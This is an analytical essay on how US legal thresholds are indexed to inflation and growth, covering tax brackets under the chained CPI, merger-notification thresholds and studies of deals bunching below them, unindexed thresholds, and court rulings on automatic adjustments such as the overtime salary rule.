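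CBO expected the chained index to grow about 0.25 percentage points a year more slowly than the ordinary one. The effect grows over time. In an example from Tax Foundation's *It Matters How Tax Brackets Are Adjusted*, a taxpayer under chained indexing pays $8.75 more in 2004 and $168.75 more in 2015. The chained CPI usually grows more slowly, but McClelland (2023) points out in *Adjusting the Individual Income Tax for Inflation* that it did not during the pandemic.

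CBO's estimate has been fairly accurate over the longer period. From the year ending August 2017 to the year ending August 2025, the ordinary CPI rose by about 31.1 percent and the chained CPI by 28.1 percent, a gap of about 0.3 points a year. If Congress had kept the ordinary CPI, the top rate for single people would have started at about $655,700 in 2026 instead of $640,600.

The switch to the chained CPI raises taxes by a much smaller share of income for people with very high incomes. If we apply both indexes to the original 2018 thresholds and count only the brackets, a single person with $60,000 of taxable income would pay about $120 more in 2026 under the chained CPI, or 0.2 percent of that income. With $300,000, the extra tax is about $740, or 0.25 percent. With $10 million, it is about $1,040, or 0.01 percent, because the extra tax stops growing once income passes the top threshold.

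In 2013, President Obama proposed using the chained CPI for both taxes and Social Security benefits, and groups representing retirees objected strongly. The 2017 act applied it only to taxes, so retirees' benefits still follow a fixed-basket index while their tax brackets follow one that rises more slowly. The same bureau publishes both official indexes by documented methods. Accuracy alone seems unlikely to explain why Congress used a different one for each purpose.

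The drafters did take care with the transition. Many older tax provisions have base years before 2016, and recalculating them with the chained CPI from the beginning would have undone part of their past increases. Section 1(f) instead joins the two indexes at 2016:

index ratio = (ordinary CPI in 2016 ÷ ordinary CPI in base year) × (chained CPI now ÷ chained CPI in 2016)

Each amount keeps the growth it had under the old index and follows the new one from then on. To allow for changes in how the ordinary CPI is calculated, the statute also requires using the version "most consistent with" the index for 1986.

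### Which version of a revised index counts

The chained CPI requires data on what people bought as well as on prices, and the spending data arrive months later. The bureau therefore publishes an initial estimate and revises it over about the next year. Crawford and Stewart's warning to private parties about this index seems to apply equally to Congress.

Congress dealt with revisions by fixing which version of the data counts. The IRS must use the latest values available on the day the bureau first publishes the chained CPI for August. For the 2026 brackets, that day was in September 2025. The rule covers both the base period and the current one, so the IRS compares figures from the same set of data. Later revisions do not change tables that the IRS has already issued. The FTC has no such rule for GNP, although its thresholds have moved when statisticians revised past figures. The tax rule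 still depends on the bureau having data to publish, which became a problem when the bureau could not collect most prices for October 2025.

The 2027 figures illustrate the vintage rule. The 2025 tax law capped a credit for employers who provide childcare at $500,000 for 2026 and indexed the cap from then on. Newsroom America's *IRS Announces 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026) gives the 2027 cap as $515,943.67. Because this figure is not rounded, it implies that the index rose by 3.19 percent from the year ending August 2025 to the year ending August 2026. But the top bracket threshold rose by 3.24 percent, and the difference is too large to be explained by rounding.

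Both 2027 amounts use the same current price level, so the difference must come from the figure for the year ending August 2025. The IRS used an early estimate of that figure for the 2026 brackets and a revised one as the base for the childcare credit. Judging from the two rates, the bureau had raised its estimate by about 0.05 percent. The estate tax exclusion, the amount heirs can receive free of that tax, fits this explanation. It starts from $15 million and is rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a 3.19 percent increase gives the published $15.48 million, while 3.24 percent would give $15.49 million.

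With the revised figure, the top rate in 2026 would have started at an income about $325 to $350 higher for a single person, saving them at most $7 in tax. The error does not carry over to the 2027 brackets, because the IRS calculates them from 2017 prices again. Congress gave up a trivial amount of accuracy so that taxpayers and employers could rely on a published table.

### The extra adjustment for lower brackets

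Congress can still change indexed amounts. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made the seven rates permanent and gave the lower brackets what Bloomberg Tax's *2026 Tax Projections* calls "steeper adjustments". The table shows the effect on single people. Each row gives the taxable income at which a rate begins, and the original amounts are those Congress set for 2018.

| Rate | Original | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Rise in 2026 | Rise in 2027 |
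|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $9,525 | $11,925 | $12,400 | $12,800 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 22% | $38,700 | $48,475 | $50,400 | $52,025 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 24% | $82,500 | $103,350 | $105,700 | $109,125 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 32% | $157,500 | $197,300 | $201,775 | $208,325 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 35% | $200,000 | $250,525 | $256,225 | $264,550 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 37% | $500,000 | $626,350 | $640,600 | $661,375 | 2.3% | 3.2% |

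The 2027 thresholds for married couples filing jointly are twice these amounts, except that the top rate begins at $793,650. The standard deduction for 2027 is $16,600 for a single person and $33,200 for a couple.

Tax Foundation's *2026 Tax Brackets* puts the average increase in indexed amounts for 2026 at about 2.7 percent. The two lowest thresholds rose by 4 percent and the rest by 2.3 percent, because Congress changed the base year for the two lowest from 2017 to 2016. This adds one more year of inflation, about 1.65 percent, to their adjustment. Congress left the original dollar amounts and the tax rates unchanged. The extra increase happens only once, but every later adjustment builds on the higher level.

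Without this change, the 22 percent rate would have started at $49,575 in 2026 instead of $50,400, and the 12 percent rate at $12,200 instead of $12,400. A single person with taxable income above $50,400 saves $86.50, however high their income, because high earners also pay the lower rates on their first slices of income. Someone with less than $12,200 of taxable income saves nothing. The person with $60,000 gets back about 70 percent of what the switch to the chained CPI had cost them by 2026.

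The same law raised the maximum child tax credit to $2,200 and indexed it for the first time, which brought it to $2,300 for 2027. But as ABC News reports, the law did not index the new deductions for tips, overtime pay and people aged 65 and older, which all expire after 2028. Inflation will reduce their value each year until then. Congress has left some other tax thresholds unindexed for decades.

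Sometimes an agency chooses the index. Tax credits for health insurance depend on a measure of how quickly premiums grow. Through 2025 the measure used spending per person in employers' health plans, and the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026) describes a change in the method from 2026. Changing the measure changes how much people must pay toward their insurance, even if the rest of the formula stays the same.

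Indexing brackets to prices instead of wages also affects who pays. If the worker in the first example had received a 10 percent raise with no inflation, the threshold would have stayed at $20,000 and the tax would still have risen from 20 to 20.9 percent of income. Indexing to average wages would prevent this for a worker whose pay grows at the average rate, but it would raise less revenue than price indexing whenever wages outpace prices. A supporter of price indexing can reply that people with higher real incomes can afford to pay a larger share. That is a reasonable view of fairness, but whether it is right doesn't depend on how accurate the CPI is.

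## Do indexed thresholds keep catching the right cases?

Merger thresholds and tax brackets have moved as Congress's formulas prescribe, apart from some small errors. But a threshold can select the wrong cases for decades even if officials apply its formula correctly, because the calculation doesn't depend on the threshold's purpose.

Merger notification lets the antitrust agencies decide whether to challenge a deal while the companies are still separate, since undoing a completed merger is difficult, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains. The right cases are mergers that might harm competition. Congress used size to find them, assuming that small mergers rarely do much harm. Indexing can keep a size cutoff in step with the economy without making size a better guide to harm.

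### How many deals companies report

Congress never indexed the old $15 million reporting threshold, so inflation and growth pushed more and more deals above it. In fiscal 2000, the threshold's last full year, companies reported 4,926 deals, according to the FTC. Soon after the threshold rose to $50 million, the FTC (2001) predicted a dramatic decline in filings. Companies reported only 1,187 deals in fiscal 2002.

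The number of reported deals has since followed the merger market. It rose to 2,201 in fiscal 2007, then fell to 716 in 2009 and recovered to 1,166 in 2010 (FTC, 2011). The threshold moved by 6 percent or less in each of those years, so it had little to do with the swings. In fiscal 2025 companies reported 2,006 deals, according to the National Law Review's *Annual HSR Report* (2026). That is slightly fewer than in 2007, although GNP had roughly doubled. This is roughly what one would hope for from a threshold tied to GNP, but the number of deals swings so much that comparing two years gives only weak evidence.

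The mix of reported deals has changed more than their number. Deals worth $1 billion or more made up 13.3 percent of reported deals in fiscal 2019 and 31.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The main threshold rose by about 40 percent between those years, so general growth in dollar amounts probably explains only part of the increase.

These counts leave out the deals that companies don't have to report, and those are the ones that matter most for judging the threshold.

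### The deals that became exempt in 2001

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the jump from $15 million to $50 million to study what happens when mergers stop being reportable. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because the merger boom of the late 1990s ended at about the same time. Wollmann therefore made two comparisons at once. One was between mergers of companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, and mergers of companies in different industries. The other was between newly exempt deals and larger deals that companies still had to report:

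effect = (change in same-industry deals − change in other deals, among newly exempt deals) − (the same difference, among deals that stayed reportable)

A recession or a stock market crash should largely cancel out of this calculation, unless it happens to affect small same-industry deals in particular.

Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) compares yearly averages for 1994–2000 and 2002–2011. Reports of deals in the newly exempt range fell from 1,732 a year to 5. Investigations of such deals fell from 160 a year to 12, while investigations of larger deals fell only from 286 to 250. The 12 is partly a guess, because Wollmann lacked the FTC's count and doubled the Justice Department's instead. The agencies could still legally challenge an exempt merger, but they no longer heard about most of them.

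Companies carried out about 324 more same-industry mergers a year than expected from the comparison groups. The estimate falls to 235 without deals above $150 million and to 241 without software companies, so neither large deals nor software companies account for most of the increase. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the increase to companies attempting mergers they would not have attempted if the deals had been subject to review.

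The dollar figures need more care. Multiplying 324 mergers by ten years and by the average target's revenue of $15.42 million gives about $50 billion of affected output, although the appendix prints $53 billion. A second method gives $60.6 billion, but it depends on an estimate of $9 billion a year with a standard error of $42 billion, which is too imprecise to be useful. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) gives a figure of over $400 billion, but this covers all exempt same-industry mergers since 1994, including those that would have happened anyway.

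Wollmann studied a single large increase, not yearly indexing, but indexing has since preserved the exemption and enlarged it in real terms.

A 2026 study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, follows the same reform over two decades by comparing industries with many newly exempt deals to industries with few. It also reports a shift toward same-industry deals and toward companies that make repeated acquisitions. A companion article, PYMNTS's *The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026), reports that this shift occurred particularly in services.

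The two accounts partly conflict, because the extra mergers Wollmann found were small, whereas the 2026 study reports a shift toward larger deals. The 2026 study also found sharply different responses in goods-producing and service industries, which makes a single economy-wide estimate harder to interpret. It describes its results as "stylized facts" associated with the reform, a more cautious claim than Wollmann's.

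Missing prices might explain part of the difference in deal size. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) examined more than 123,000 deals announced between 1994 and 2011 and found no published price for about 60 percent of them. After 2001 the number of unpriced deals grew nearly 50 percent relative to priced ones. Lawyers commonly warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can attract the agencies' attention, so the parties have a reason to keep quiet. If buyers of small companies stopped publishing prices, the average deal with a recorded price would be larger even if companies were making just as many small deals.

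### Deals just below the moving cutoff

If companies adjust deals to avoid notification, more deals should fall just below the threshold than just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Wollmann did not test for it because buyers and sellers favor round numbers and Congress had set the threshold at one, $50 million. In the data, 293 deals were worth exactly that amount, while the neighboring $100,000 intervals contained 10 or fewer each. Wollmann also thought bunching unlikely because the law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification.

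In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart report that an abnormal number of US deals between 2001 and 2019 fell just below the notification threshold, and that the excess moved each year as the threshold changed. Indexing helped them interpret this pattern, because a preference for round numbers can explain a cluster at $50 million but not one just below $63.4 million.

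Hotel and real estate deals, which never require notification, did not bunch below the threshold. Deals also did not bunch below the following year's threshold, so companies seem to have responded to the threshold in force at the time. These two checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the bunching.

A buyer can lower the price that counts toward the threshold in several ways. Suppose the threshold is $90 million and both sides think a company is worth $95 million. The buyer could offer $80 million at closing and an earnout, a later payment of up to $15 million if sales reach a set level. If the buyer values that uncertain payment at $9 million, the deal counts as $89 million and needs no notice. Kepler and colleagues found that earnouts were more common in deals just below the threshold. In these deals, buyers also paid lower premiums for private companies and compensated sellers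 in other ways, such as keeping the company's chief executive or accepting more of the risk that the seller's promises about the business would prove false.

Deals just below the threshold were more often between companies in the same industry, especially in the same state and in concentrated industries. When direct competitors merged in these deals, their rivals' share prices rose, consistent with investors expecting weaker competition. In retail, prices of the affected products rose after such deals.

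A public company is harder to undervalue because anyone can look up its share price. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, by Aggarwal and Baxamusa, confirmed the bunching among deals for private companies but found none among deals for public ones, even among mergers of competitors. Exempt deals for public companies still seemed to weaken competition, which suggests that manipulation is only part of the problem.

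Aggarwal and Baxamusa compared 483 deals for public companies within $50 million below the threshold with 469 within $50 million above it. After exempt deals, research and development spending fell by 14 percent and patenting by 34 percent relative to reportable deals. Buyers in exempt deals were also about 21 percentage points more likely to close a target's workplaces within three years. Because a $40 million company may differ from a $140 million one in many ways, they repeated the main tests around the 2001 change and for the 201 deals within $10 million of the threshold, and found effects in the same direction.

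Aggarwal and Baxamusa found that buyers paid premiums about 8.5 percentage points higher just below the threshold. Kepler and colleagues found lower premiums there, but for private companies, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A buyer who doesn't need to disguise the price can give the seller part of the gains from avoiding review.

The size of the effects is harder to accept. The agencies investigated only about 8.4 percent of the deals reported in 2020 that were within $50 million above the threshold. If notification causes a 34 percent difference in patenting, it must do so mostly by discouraging companies that the agencies never investigate. Aggarwal and Baxamusa argue that it does, because a company that has filed once can expect more scrutiny later. They found weaker effects when a company made an exempt purchase after a reportable one, but they acknowledge that companies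 buying in that order may differ from the rest.

### Whether the additional mergers do harm

More mergers are not necessarily worse for consumers. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but argues that Wollmann's data cannot show that these mergers were anticompetitive. Companies may have merged because exemption saved them time and money, or because they no longer feared a mistaken challenge. Wollmann had similarly conceded that the original paper did not weigh the harm from consolidation against the benefits of a higher threshold.

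Stapp also objects to using industry codes to identify competitors, because two companies can share a code and never compete for a customer. In 52 of the 80 cartel cases in a study Stapp cites, the industry was at least 100 times larger than the apparent market. This is a good reason not to infer higher prices from Wollmann's count. It is a weaker objection to the count itself, because broad codes would mix harmless deals into the same-industry group both before and after 2001, which would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

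Blocked mergers averaged 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after it, which Stapp considers too few for a reliable comparison.

Wollmann's later paper on kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers much of this criticism. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use nearby clinics, and a researcher can identify local competitors without industry codes. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. The paper covers about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, about half of them reportable. When a purchase would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC required the buyer to sell clinics in up to about 90 percent of reportable cases but almost never in exempt ones.

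After the exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent, and hospitalization rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger in the period would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits, mostly by discouraging harmful deals, and cost the agencies about $10 million. That comparison excludes companies' spending on filing, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if that spending were large.

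*In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023), by contrast, found no evidence that hospital prices rose more after unreported mergers than after reported ones. The study covered 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016 and found that prices rose by about 5 percent on average. It used the FTC's own records of who filed, which is an advantage because the rules for nonprofit hospitals are complicated and even a large deal may not be reportable.

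Brand and colleagues suggest that insurers or others may have told the agencies about worrying hospital mergers anyway, which could reconcile the two studies. A large insurer that negotiates prices with both hospitals has the motive and the knowledge to complain, but dialysis patients mostly don't. If so, the threshold matters most in markets where nobody else is likely to notice a merger, and a dollar amount can't identify those markets.

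There is strong evidence that exempting deals changes what companies do. The evidence of harm is convincing for dialysis, suggestive for the retail and public-company deals, and absent for hospitals. It contradicts the assumption that small mergers are safe, but it doesn't support treating every exempt merger as harmful.

### Thresholds left unindexed

Congress would not necessarily have done better without indexing. Several well-known federal thresholds stayed at the same dollar amount for decades, and the groups they cover changed far more than the thresholds' original purposes could justify.

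| Threshold | Original amount | Share covered early on | Share covered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited investor | $200,000 income or $1 million net worth (1982) | 1.8% of households (1983) | 18.5% of households (2022) |
| Cash reporting | $10,000 (1972) | Unknown | Unknown, but about 21 million reports (fiscal 2023) |
| Tax on Social Security benefits | $25,000 for single people, $32,000 for couples (1983) | Under 10% of beneficiary families (1984) | About half (2015) |
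| Alternative minimum tax | Began as a minimum tax in 1969 | About 0.03% of tax returns (1970) | About 3% (2012) |

Accredited investors may buy securities that companies sell privately, without the disclosures required for a public offering. The Securities and Exchange Commission assumed in 1982 that people with enough money could look after themselves. If it had indexed the income and net worth thresholds to consumer prices, they would have been about $600,000 and $3 million by 2022. Because it did not, the share of households that qualified grew tenfold. The shares in the table come from a 2023 review by the commission's staff. The growth would have been even larger if Congress had not excluded the value of people's homes from net worth in 2010. Inflation is a poor way to decide who needs protection, although supporters of wider access to private investments may welcome the result.

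The cash-reporting rule requires banks to tell the Treasury about cash transactions above $10,000. Nobody counts all cash transactions, so the share that banks report is unknown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2024 that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $73,000 in 2023. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in each year since 2014. Investigators looked at only about 5 percent of the reports filed over the decade, although a report that seems useless when filed can matter years later.

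The tax on Social Security benefits is different because the growth in the number of people taxed was partly intentional. The thresholds apply to other income plus half of a retiree's benefits. Congress did not index them, and the official estimates of how much the 1983 law would help Social Security's finances counted on rising revenue from the tax. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1984 and 2025, so $25,000 in 1984 was equivalent to about $77,000 in 2025. Leaving a threshold unindexed is an effective but not very open way for a legislature to phase in a broader tax without voting again.

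Congress created the first minimum tax in 1969, after the Treasury reported that 155 people with high incomes had paid no federal income tax in a recent year. Its successor, the alternative minimum tax, makes people calculate their tax a second way, with fewer deductions, and pay the higher amount. The exemption that kept ordinary families out of it did not rise with inflation. From 2001 Congress repeatedly raised the exemption for a year or two at a time. Without the last of these increases, the tax would have reached roughly 30 million taxpayers in 2012 instead of about 4 million. Congress indexed the exemption in January 2013.

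Inflation caused a large part of the change in each case, and indexing to prices would have removed that part. Some of these shares would still have changed, because real incomes and wealth also grew.

### The original cutoff and its errors

The alternative minimum tax also shows how indexing can preserve a mistake. After 2013, the number who paid it stayed at around 4 to 5 million. Many were families with several children or high state taxes, not the wealthy people who had prompted the original law. Indexing kept the tax from spreading further but did not exempt the people it already covered. Their number fell to about 200,000 in 2018 only because Congress had greatly raised the exemptions the year before.

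The merger threshold has the same problem. Indexing preserves the level in force when it began, and the $50 million that Congress chose in 2000 had no special connection to competitive harm. If Congress had instead indexed the original $15 million to GNP from 1976, the threshold would now be close to $250 million. Either approach preserves a level that Congress once chose, and no formula can determine which is better.

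Dialysis shows how a single size cutoff can miss mergers that harm competition. According to Wollmann, a local market might consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. A merger between them would eliminate all competition in that market, but it would have been exempt even under the 1976 threshold. A chain of twelve such clinics would cost about $36 million to $60 million, enough to require notice under the 1976 threshold but usually not under the one set in 2001. The 2001 increase therefore exempted many chain acquisitions in addition to the small local mergers that were already exempt, and indexing has kept both exempt.

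Size can also mislead when a company's value doesn't appear in its accounts. A business that has developed its own patents or software may have few assets on its books and little revenue. Buying it can then fall outside the tests of company size. Wollmann points out that a buyer could therefore pay up to $404 million in 2022, much more than the main threshold, without giving notice. Indexing has since raised that ceiling to $535.5 million.

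Publishing a threshold in advance helps honest companies plan, but it also helps other companies avoid review. A company whose deal falls between the old and new thresholds can delay closing until the new one takes effect. A fixed threshold would not solve this, since companies would know it years ahead.

Most of the proposed remedies add another test instead of changing the index. Aggarwal and Baxamusa suggest lowering the threshold, or requiring notice of all mergers between competitors or of deals in concentrated industries. Kepler and colleagues want the agencies to use more judgment about which smaller deals to examine. Washington, California and Colorado have adopted their own notification laws. Wollmann favors much wider notification with a simpler form for small deals, so the FTC would learn of the clinic mergers without requiring a full filing from the owners.

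## When have courts accepted or struck down indexing?

The leading court cases on indexing concern subjects other than merger thresholds and tax brackets. Lawsuits against the FTC over merger notification have mostly challenged rules that required the agency's judgment. The drug industry challenged a 2013 rule that extended notification to certain patent licenses, and lost on appeal in 2015. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, sued in January 2025 over a longer notification form. Neither suit disputed the yearly change in the dollar thresholds.

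Taxpayers have asked courts for more indexing. In *Hellermann v. Commissioner* (1981), the sellers of some buildings argued that part of their gain reflected only inflation, so the Constitution did not let Congress tax it as income. The US Tax Court disagreed. Congress may index a tax, but the Constitution does not require it to.

### Why a prescribed calculation leaves little to dispute

When Congress prescribes the original amount, the index and the base period, an objection to the new threshold is an objection to the formula, and a court cannot change a statutory formula unless it violates the Constitution. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to invite public comments on draft rules (notice and comment), but an agency can skip this step when it has good reason to find it unnecessary. Agencies can usually skip it when they update these thresholds, because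 comments cannot change the result of a calculation that leaves the agency no discretion.

Someone could challenge an arithmetic mistake in court, but an agency can correct one much faster than a court can rule, as the IRS did with its 2026 tables. Each merger threshold also lasts only about a year.

The FTC's apparent use of a single quarter of GNP looks open to dispute. It produced a threshold of $92 million in 2021, when average output over the fiscal year would have given roughly $93 million. A company with a $92.5 million deal could have argued that it didn't need to notify. But the filing fee for a deal of that size was $45,000, much less than the cost of a lawsuit. The apparent error in the 2014 threshold only excused companies from notifying, so they had no reason to complain.

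### Formulas that Congress wrote

People have fought hardest over automatic adjustments to pay. In 1989 Congress tied its members' pay and that of federal judges to the Employment Cost Index, a published statistic on wages. Representative John Boehner argued that the annual raises violated the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which delays any law changing members' pay until after the next House election. In *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument. It reasoned that the 1989 act was the law that changed members' pay, and that the 1990 election had come before the first automatic raise. Later raises only carried out that law, so they did not each have to wait for another election.

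Congress withheld the judges' raises in several years during the 1990s, and some judges sued. The Constitution forbids Congress from reducing a sitting judge's pay, but it was unclear whether withholding a raise counted as a reduction. In 1980 the Supreme Court had held that Congress could cancel a judge's raise before it took effect, but not afterwards. In *Beer v. United States* (2012), the appeals court found that this ruling did not apply because the 1989 act set the raises by a precise formula and limited judges' outside earnings in return. The court reasoned that judges could reasonably rely on the raises, so withholding them reduced judges' pay. It awarded back pay, and a district judge's salary rose from $174,000 in 2013 to $199,100 in 2014.

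*Beer* is a narrow precedent because it rests on a constitutional clause that protects only judges. Congress has repeatedly blocked the raises that the same 1989 act provides for its own members. Someone who expects a merger threshold to rise next year has no similar protection, so Congress could suspend the indexing formula before the next adjustment.

An agency cannot suspend indexing that Congress has required. In 2015 Congress ordered agencies to adjust their civil penalties for inflation every year, without notice and comment. The highway safety agency raised its penalty for carmakers that miss fuel economy standards from $5.50 to $14 for each tenth of a mile per gallon, then postponed the increase indefinitely in 2017. A federal appeals court in New York struck down the postponement in 2018, and in 2020 it struck down a later rule that returned the penalty to $5.50. Congress, which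 can change the law, set the penalty to zero in 2025.

### The overtime salary threshold

The Department of Labor, by contrast, wrote its own indexing formula for overtime pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires overtime pay for most employees who work more than 40 hours a week. It exempts anyone employed in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity" and lets the department define those terms. Congress did not mention salary, but the department has required a minimum salary for the exemption since 1938, when it was $30 a week. To be exempt, an employee must generally earn at least the minimum and also have duties that qualify. The minimum salary saves employers and inspectors from examining the duties of people who are clearly not managers or professionals.

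*Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), the Eastern District of Texas' ruling in *Texas v. Department of Labor*, shows how badly the department maintained this threshold. From 1958, the department tried to choose a salary that would exclude no more than about 10 percent of the employees with qualifying duties, even in the lowest-paid regions and industries. In 1975 it instead raised the existing amounts by somewhat less than consumer prices had risen. The new amounts were meant to last only until the Bureau of Labor Statistics finished a study of salaries, but the department never completed the process, and they stayed in place for 29 years.

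The salary thresholds for exemption from overtime pay were meant to screen out ordinary workers, but by 1991 the lowest of them no longer excluded people working full time at the federal minimum wage. That wage was $4.25 an hour, or $170 for a 40-hour week, which equaled the minimum salary for exempt professionals and exceeded the $155 minimum for executives. Both minimums applied with a strict test of duties, while a more lenient test required $250.

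In 2004 the department raised the threshold to $455 a week, about the 20th percentile of earnings for full-time salaried workers in the South and in retail. It declined requests for automatic increases, saying that nothing in the history of the statute or its regulations supported them.

The Department of Labor reversed its position on indexing in 2016. A new rule doubled the overtime salary threshold to $913 a week, the 40th percentile of salaried workers' earnings in the South. Every three years, an update would have reset the threshold to the same percentile of current earnings, rather than holding its purchasing power constant.

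Employers' groups warned that raising the threshold could itself push up this index. If a company moves its lowest-paid salaried employees to hourly pay because they are no longer exempt, they drop out of the earnings data, and the 40th percentile of the remaining employees rises even though nobody has received a raise. The department expected this effect to be small.

Twenty-one states and many business groups sued. In *State of Nevada et al v. United States Department of Labor* (2017), Judge Amos Mazzant of the Eastern District of Texas held the rule invalid because its salary threshold was so high that it made many employees' duties irrelevant. According to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2017), the judge also held the automatic updates unlawful, but declined to say whether the department could use a salary test at all. He struck down the updates along with the threshold they would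 have adjusted, so the ruling gave little guidance about indexing itself.

The Department of Labor (2017) appealed that October. In 2019 it issued a new rule that set the threshold at $684 from January 2020 and left out automatic updates.

### The ruling in Texas v. Department of Labor

In April 2024 the department tried again with a rule that would raise the threshold to $844 in July 2024 and to $1,128, the 35th percentile in the lowest-paid region, in January 2025. The threshold would then update automatically every three years from July 2027. Texas and a group of businesses sued in the Eastern District of Texas (*State Of Texas v. United States Department of Labor et al*, 2024). Three days before the first increase, Judge Sean Jordan blocked the rule, but only for Texas as an employer. The increase took effect elsewhere, and about a million employees lost their exemption. On November 15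 the judge struck down the whole rule nationwide.

Most of the opinion is about the salary levels. Two months earlier, in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had ruled that the department could use salary as a proxy for duties. But it warned that a proxy that often gives different results from Congress's test effectively replaces it. Judge Jordan concluded that the new levels did so. Of the 12.7 million salaried white-collar employees who earned less than $1,128 a week, 4.8 million, or 38 percent, had duties that would qualify for the exemption.

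The Eastern District of Texas misread this figure to mean that the threshold would exclude two out of every five employees who pass the duties test. The figure is the share of lower-paid employees who pass the test. According to the department's data, about 30.1 million employees passed in total, so a $1,128 threshold would have excluded about 16 percent of them. That is more than the 10 percent target the department once paired with a stricter duties test, but by much less than the judge believed.

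The judge also struck down the July 2024 increase of 23 percent, even though consumer prices had risen by about 22 percent since January 2020. This court would therefore probably have rejected automatic updates tied to prices too.

The judge in the Eastern District of Texas gave three reasons for striking down the updates. The first was that the department lacked authority to make them. The department argued that Congress had not prohibited indexing, but the judge replied that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Congress has authorized indexing elsewhere, including for pension funding and offshore oil leases, but it indexed none of the wages in the Fair Labor Standards Act. A 2012 bill to index this salary threshold did not pass. The department had also said in 2004 that automatic increases would be contrary to what Congress intended.

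The 2012 bill is weak evidence about a law from 1938, because most bills fail. The minimum wage is a poor comparison, because Congress sets the wage itself but delegated the terms of the exemption. The 2004 statement is more damaging, since the department had considered the same statute and reached the opposite conclusion.

The judge also objected that the index had nothing to do with job duties. It measured what salaried employees in one part of the country earned, whatever their work. On the day of an update, millions of people could lose their exemption even though neither their duties nor their pay had changed. This criticism is fair, but a fixed salary threshold has a similar effect. Between 1975 and 2004, rising wages lifted people above one while their duties stayed the same.

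Finally, the automatic updates bypassed notice and comment. The statute requires the department to define the exemption "from time to time by regulations" and specifically refers to the Administrative Procedure Act. Judge Jordan read this as requiring a new rulemaking for every change, in which the department would study current conditions and respond to comments. The department argued that its long gaps between rules showed that updating was difficult and that automatic updates would help. The judge called this explanation "puzzling" because the department was admitting that it had held rulemakings too rarely and proposing to hold them even less often.

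The department's better argument was that it had already taken comments on the formula before adopting it. The rule also let it delay an update while it considered changes. One round of comments is enough if the formula is the regulation, because each update is then a calculation that requires no judgment, but not if Congress wanted the department to judge each new salary afresh. The words "from time to time" favor the judge's reading but don't settle the question, because a department could adopt a formula and still revise it from time to time.

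### How the case ended

In December 2024 a second federal judge, in the Northern District of Texas, struck down the rule in a case brought by the software company Flint Avenue. The government appealed both decisions, as Higher Ed Dive (2025) reported. The Trump administration then decided to reconsider the rule, and in April 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) paused the Texas appeal at the government's request.

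The appeals court never decided whether Judge Jordan was right. *Labor Department Drops Defense of Biden-Era Overtime Expansion* (Purifoy, 2026) reported on May 5 that the department had agreed to dismiss the Flint Avenue appeal. The court dismissed both appeals that week without ruling on the merits, which left the trial judges' decisions in force.

The Department of Labor then restored the 2019 text in a technical amendment, *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions for Executive, Administrative, Professional, Outside Sales* (2026). It skipped notice and comment because it was only carrying out the courts' orders and had no discretion. The argument for automatic updates is similar, except that the instruction comes from the department's own formula rather than from a court.

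The threshold is therefore back at its January 2020 level of $684 a week. Consumer prices rose by about 26 percent between then and September 2025, so the threshold has begun to lose real value, as it did after 1975.

### Agency formulas still in force

Other agencies index thresholds without an explicit instruction from Congress. In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted one such rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*. Among other changes, the rule raised the size at which a bank must have an annual independent audit from $500 million in assets to $1 billion, which freed about 780 banks from the requirement.

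The FDIC will adjust this and most of the rule's other thresholds every two years from October 2027, using a consumer price index for urban wage earners. It will make an extra adjustment if prices rise by more than 8 percent in an intervening year, and will not lower a threshold when prices fall. The new amounts do not require notice and comment, and they take effect even if the FDIC fails to publish them, which makes the process more automatic than anything the Department of Labor proposed.

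The FDIC also explained why it chose a price index over GDP, which some commenters preferred. GDP had grown by 299 percent over three decades, while the price index rose by 111 percent. The agency replied that its rules target banks based on their absolute size rather than their size relative to the economy, and that statisticians often revise GDP. An explanation like this would help in court, because judges can strike down a rule if the agency does not give adequate reasons for it.

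Congress let the FDIC set the audit threshold by regulation, as long as it is at least $150 million, but said nothing about indexing. A judge who followed *Texas v. Department of Labor* closely could object to the FDIC's indexing rule on the same grounds, that the agency lacks authority to index the threshold and that automatic increases bypass notice and comment.

The FDIC's position is stronger than the Labor Department's in one respect. Congress made bank assets the test for the audit requirement, so the FDIC is adjusting the threshold in a test that Congress chose. In overtime law, the Labor Department is adjusting a salary threshold that is only a proxy for an employee's duties.

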